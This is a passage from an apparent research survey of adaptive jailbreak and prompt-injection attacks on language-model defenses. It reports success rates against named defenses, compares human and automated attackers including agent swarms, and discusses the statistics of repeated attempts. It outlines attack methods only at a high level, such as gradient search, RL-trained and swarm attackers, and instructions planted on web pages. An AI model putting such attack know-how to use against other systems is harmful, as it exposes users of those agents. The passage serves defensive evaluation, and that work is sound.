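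In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using four types of attack. The first used gradients, the second trained a model to attack by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for success), and the third used a language model to rewrite attacks and kept the most promising versions. The fourth used human attackers, including more than 500 in an online competition.

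Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the same defenses.

| How the defense works | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Adds wording optimized against known jailbreaks | RPO | 96% to 98% |
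| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check | DataSentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Runs a hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

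Static attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark. DataSentinel, the detector that asks a model to repeat a secret key, had missed at most 7% of the contaminated texts in its designers' tests.

Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures are not comparable across defenses. They mostly followed the test in each defense's original paper, so the tasks and models differ, and they chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't show that it is the strongest defense on the list. They also gave the attacker ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful, since one that fails this test may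 stop a careless attacker.

The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the hidden check, and 95% of the time with knowledge of the published method. The difference is a rough measure of how much harder the attack was when the check was secret.

Training on a fixed collection of known attacks failed because a model can learn to recognize those attacks and little else, a problem already known from image classifiers. The adversarial training that works for images instead generates new attacks against the current model throughout training.

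*AutoPI* (2026) also found that attackers with white-box access succeeded more than half the time against all eight agent defenses it tested. It argues that testers should also report which kinds of attack they covered. A hundred successful attacks might be a hundred wordings of one trick, and a developer who fixed that trick would learn nothing about other kinds of attack.

### Whether automated attackers match people

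In image recognition, simple programs were far better than any person at finding adversarial examples. With text, people did better at first. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favors the people because there were hundreds of them and only one program, but it shows that the program missed attacks people could find.

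Gradients are much less useful for text. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared a gradient-based attack with one in which a language model proposes and refines injections. On a small open model, the gradient-based attack succeeded 24.1% of the time. The language-model attack succeeded 45.2% of the time and needed only query access. Injections developed on small open models also failed to transfer to GPT-5. A developer who reports that a product resists gradient attacks has therefore shown only that it resists a fairly weak attacker.

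*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers rarely do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

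OpenAI recreated these scenarios to test GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. In its technical paper, OpenAI cautions that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people overall, because people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it misses.

By fall 2026, human attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team then built an attacker from 16 cooperating AI agents that share notes and can see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had up to 320 attempts to make a model take one specific action unrelated to the user's request.

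The table shows how many scenarios each model resisted when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon and when they ran on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
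| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared perfect in testing until it faced an attacker as capable as itself. An adaptive test's result therefore depends on the best attacker available at the time, and a good score can become outdated even if the defense doesn't change.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about finished products. The researchers switched off the safeguards that normally surround the Gemini models. They also tested mostly harmless actions, so the results give little indication of whether a model would refuse a dangerous one, such as sending money to a stranger. They chose harmless actions to measure whether models ignore unauthorized instructions of any kind, and they point out that an attacker may be able to combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful act.

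Automated attackers now match or beat people at finding the words that achieve a given goal in a given scenario, but the evidence doesn't yet show that they are as good at noticing overlooked ways into a system. Human testing also remains affordable on a small scale. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, 386 of which worked on at least one model. Each successful strategy therefore cost about $52, and an attacker can reuse it.

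Developers can also use strong automated attackers in training, but this makes the same attackers less useful as a test, as Carlini and colleagues warned. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks and reports that the model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The strong attacks and whole areas of use that OpenAI kept out of training are a better test. On these, the model's resistance ranged from about 50% to 89%, and OpenAI describes robustness as "far from solved".

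### Defenses that have held

Some defenses have survived adaptive tests. Adversarial training still gives image classifiers partial protection, and certified robustness is mathematically proven within its limits. For language models, the best results come from ordinary software that doesn't rely on the model's judgment.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets in their input. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defense setups and revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's code was the only defense that worked. It examined each reply before the user could see it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

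None of the 15,000 attacks succeeded, but they all came from one attacker, and a different one might find a form of leak that the check doesn't recognize. If they had been independent random trials, the result would put the true success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. The task also suits this kind of defense because an application that holds a secret can look for it in each reply, whereas nobody can list every harmful answer or misleading summary in advance.

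Designs such as CaMeL that limit what a deceived model can do use the same principle. They protect against whatever their rules cover, even if the attacker's wording fools the model completely.

### The dispute over progress

Rando and colleagues presented a position paper at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, claiming in its title that the field is making no progress on language models. They argue that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

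Language models are hard to defend because there is no formula for harm and no natural limit on what an attacker may write. As a result, developers can't reliably find the worst attack to train against or certify a defense. Some recent defenses try to keep a published model safe even when an attacker can retrain it, and so controls its parameters as well as its input.

Test results can be hard to compare because companies update their systems without notice, so two laboratories may test different systems under the same name. Some experiments are also too expensive to run. A rigorous backdoor test compares models trained with and without poisoned data, and one training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

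Rando and colleagues discuss several objections, including that the field looks less successful only because it has moved from artificial problems to real ones. They partly accept this, and suggest that researchers separate two aims. A study that exposes a danger in a real product can be valuable even if its terms are vague. Work meant to advance scientific understanding should focus on smaller problems with exact definitions, as the research on pixel changes did.

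Rando and colleagues argue that it is difficult even to define what a chatbot must never output, because a user can divide a harmful request into innocent questions. They are answering another objection, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples because an image classifier must label some pictures "cat" and not others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb.

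Google DeepMind's results suggest that newer models can be much harder to attack, even under an adaptive test. Against the same strong attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1 of 100 scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 66, though a model that fails in 34 scenarios is still not secure. Rando and colleagues agree that newer models may be harder to attack on average but see hardly any improvement in the worst case, a view that these results suggest is now too pessimistic.

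The last objection is that layers of safeguards may reduce the danger enough even if no single layer is reliable. Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune and layers its safeguards to make attacks harder and more costly. Rando and colleagues agree that layers protect users but worry that outsiders cannot properly test systems that are complicated and secret.

Kurakin and colleagues' experience supports that concern. They could reproduce almost none of the earlier adaptive attacks, because most researchers withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. The one open tool they found succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its external safeguards on, while a version of their own attacker succeeded in 6, with at most 25 attempts per scenario. An outside tester with only the public tool would have thought the system safer than it was.

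### Failure rates and repeated attempts

A defense with a low average failure rate can still be insecure because attackers can try again. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, by the formula given earlier.

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
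| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

If a developer cuts the failure rate to a tenth, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

As the tests of Fable 5.1 showed, real attempts are rarely independent, so the same average can describe very different situations. Suppose 100 companies use the same agent in different ways, and the average attack success rate is 1%. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts on each company's agent would break about 63 of them. If one company's agent always failed and the other 99 never did, the average would still be 1%, but the same attempts would break only that one agent.

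VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. When the model controlled a computer without safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the actual success rate within 200 attempts was the 78.6% mentioned earlier. Safeguards lowered that rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

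Attackers who learn from failure can also do better than the formula predicts. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker broke 13 of Gemini 4 Argon's 100 scenarios within 150 attempts, then broke 21 more with up to 170 more attempts per scenario. A constant success rate would have produced only about 13 more. The attacker also benefited from reusing what it learned in other scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35 scenarios within 150 attempts when the attacker neither started with a record of past successes nor built one, but only 5 when the attacker recorded what had worked and used it in later scenarios.

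Whether a lower failure rate deters attackers depends on how difficult or risky each attempt is. In the public competition, attackers needed an average of about 12 attempts per success against the weakest model and 200 against the strongest. If every attempt requires a new account and risks exposure, 200 may be too many. But an attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page gets another attempt, without further effort, whenever someone's agent reads it.
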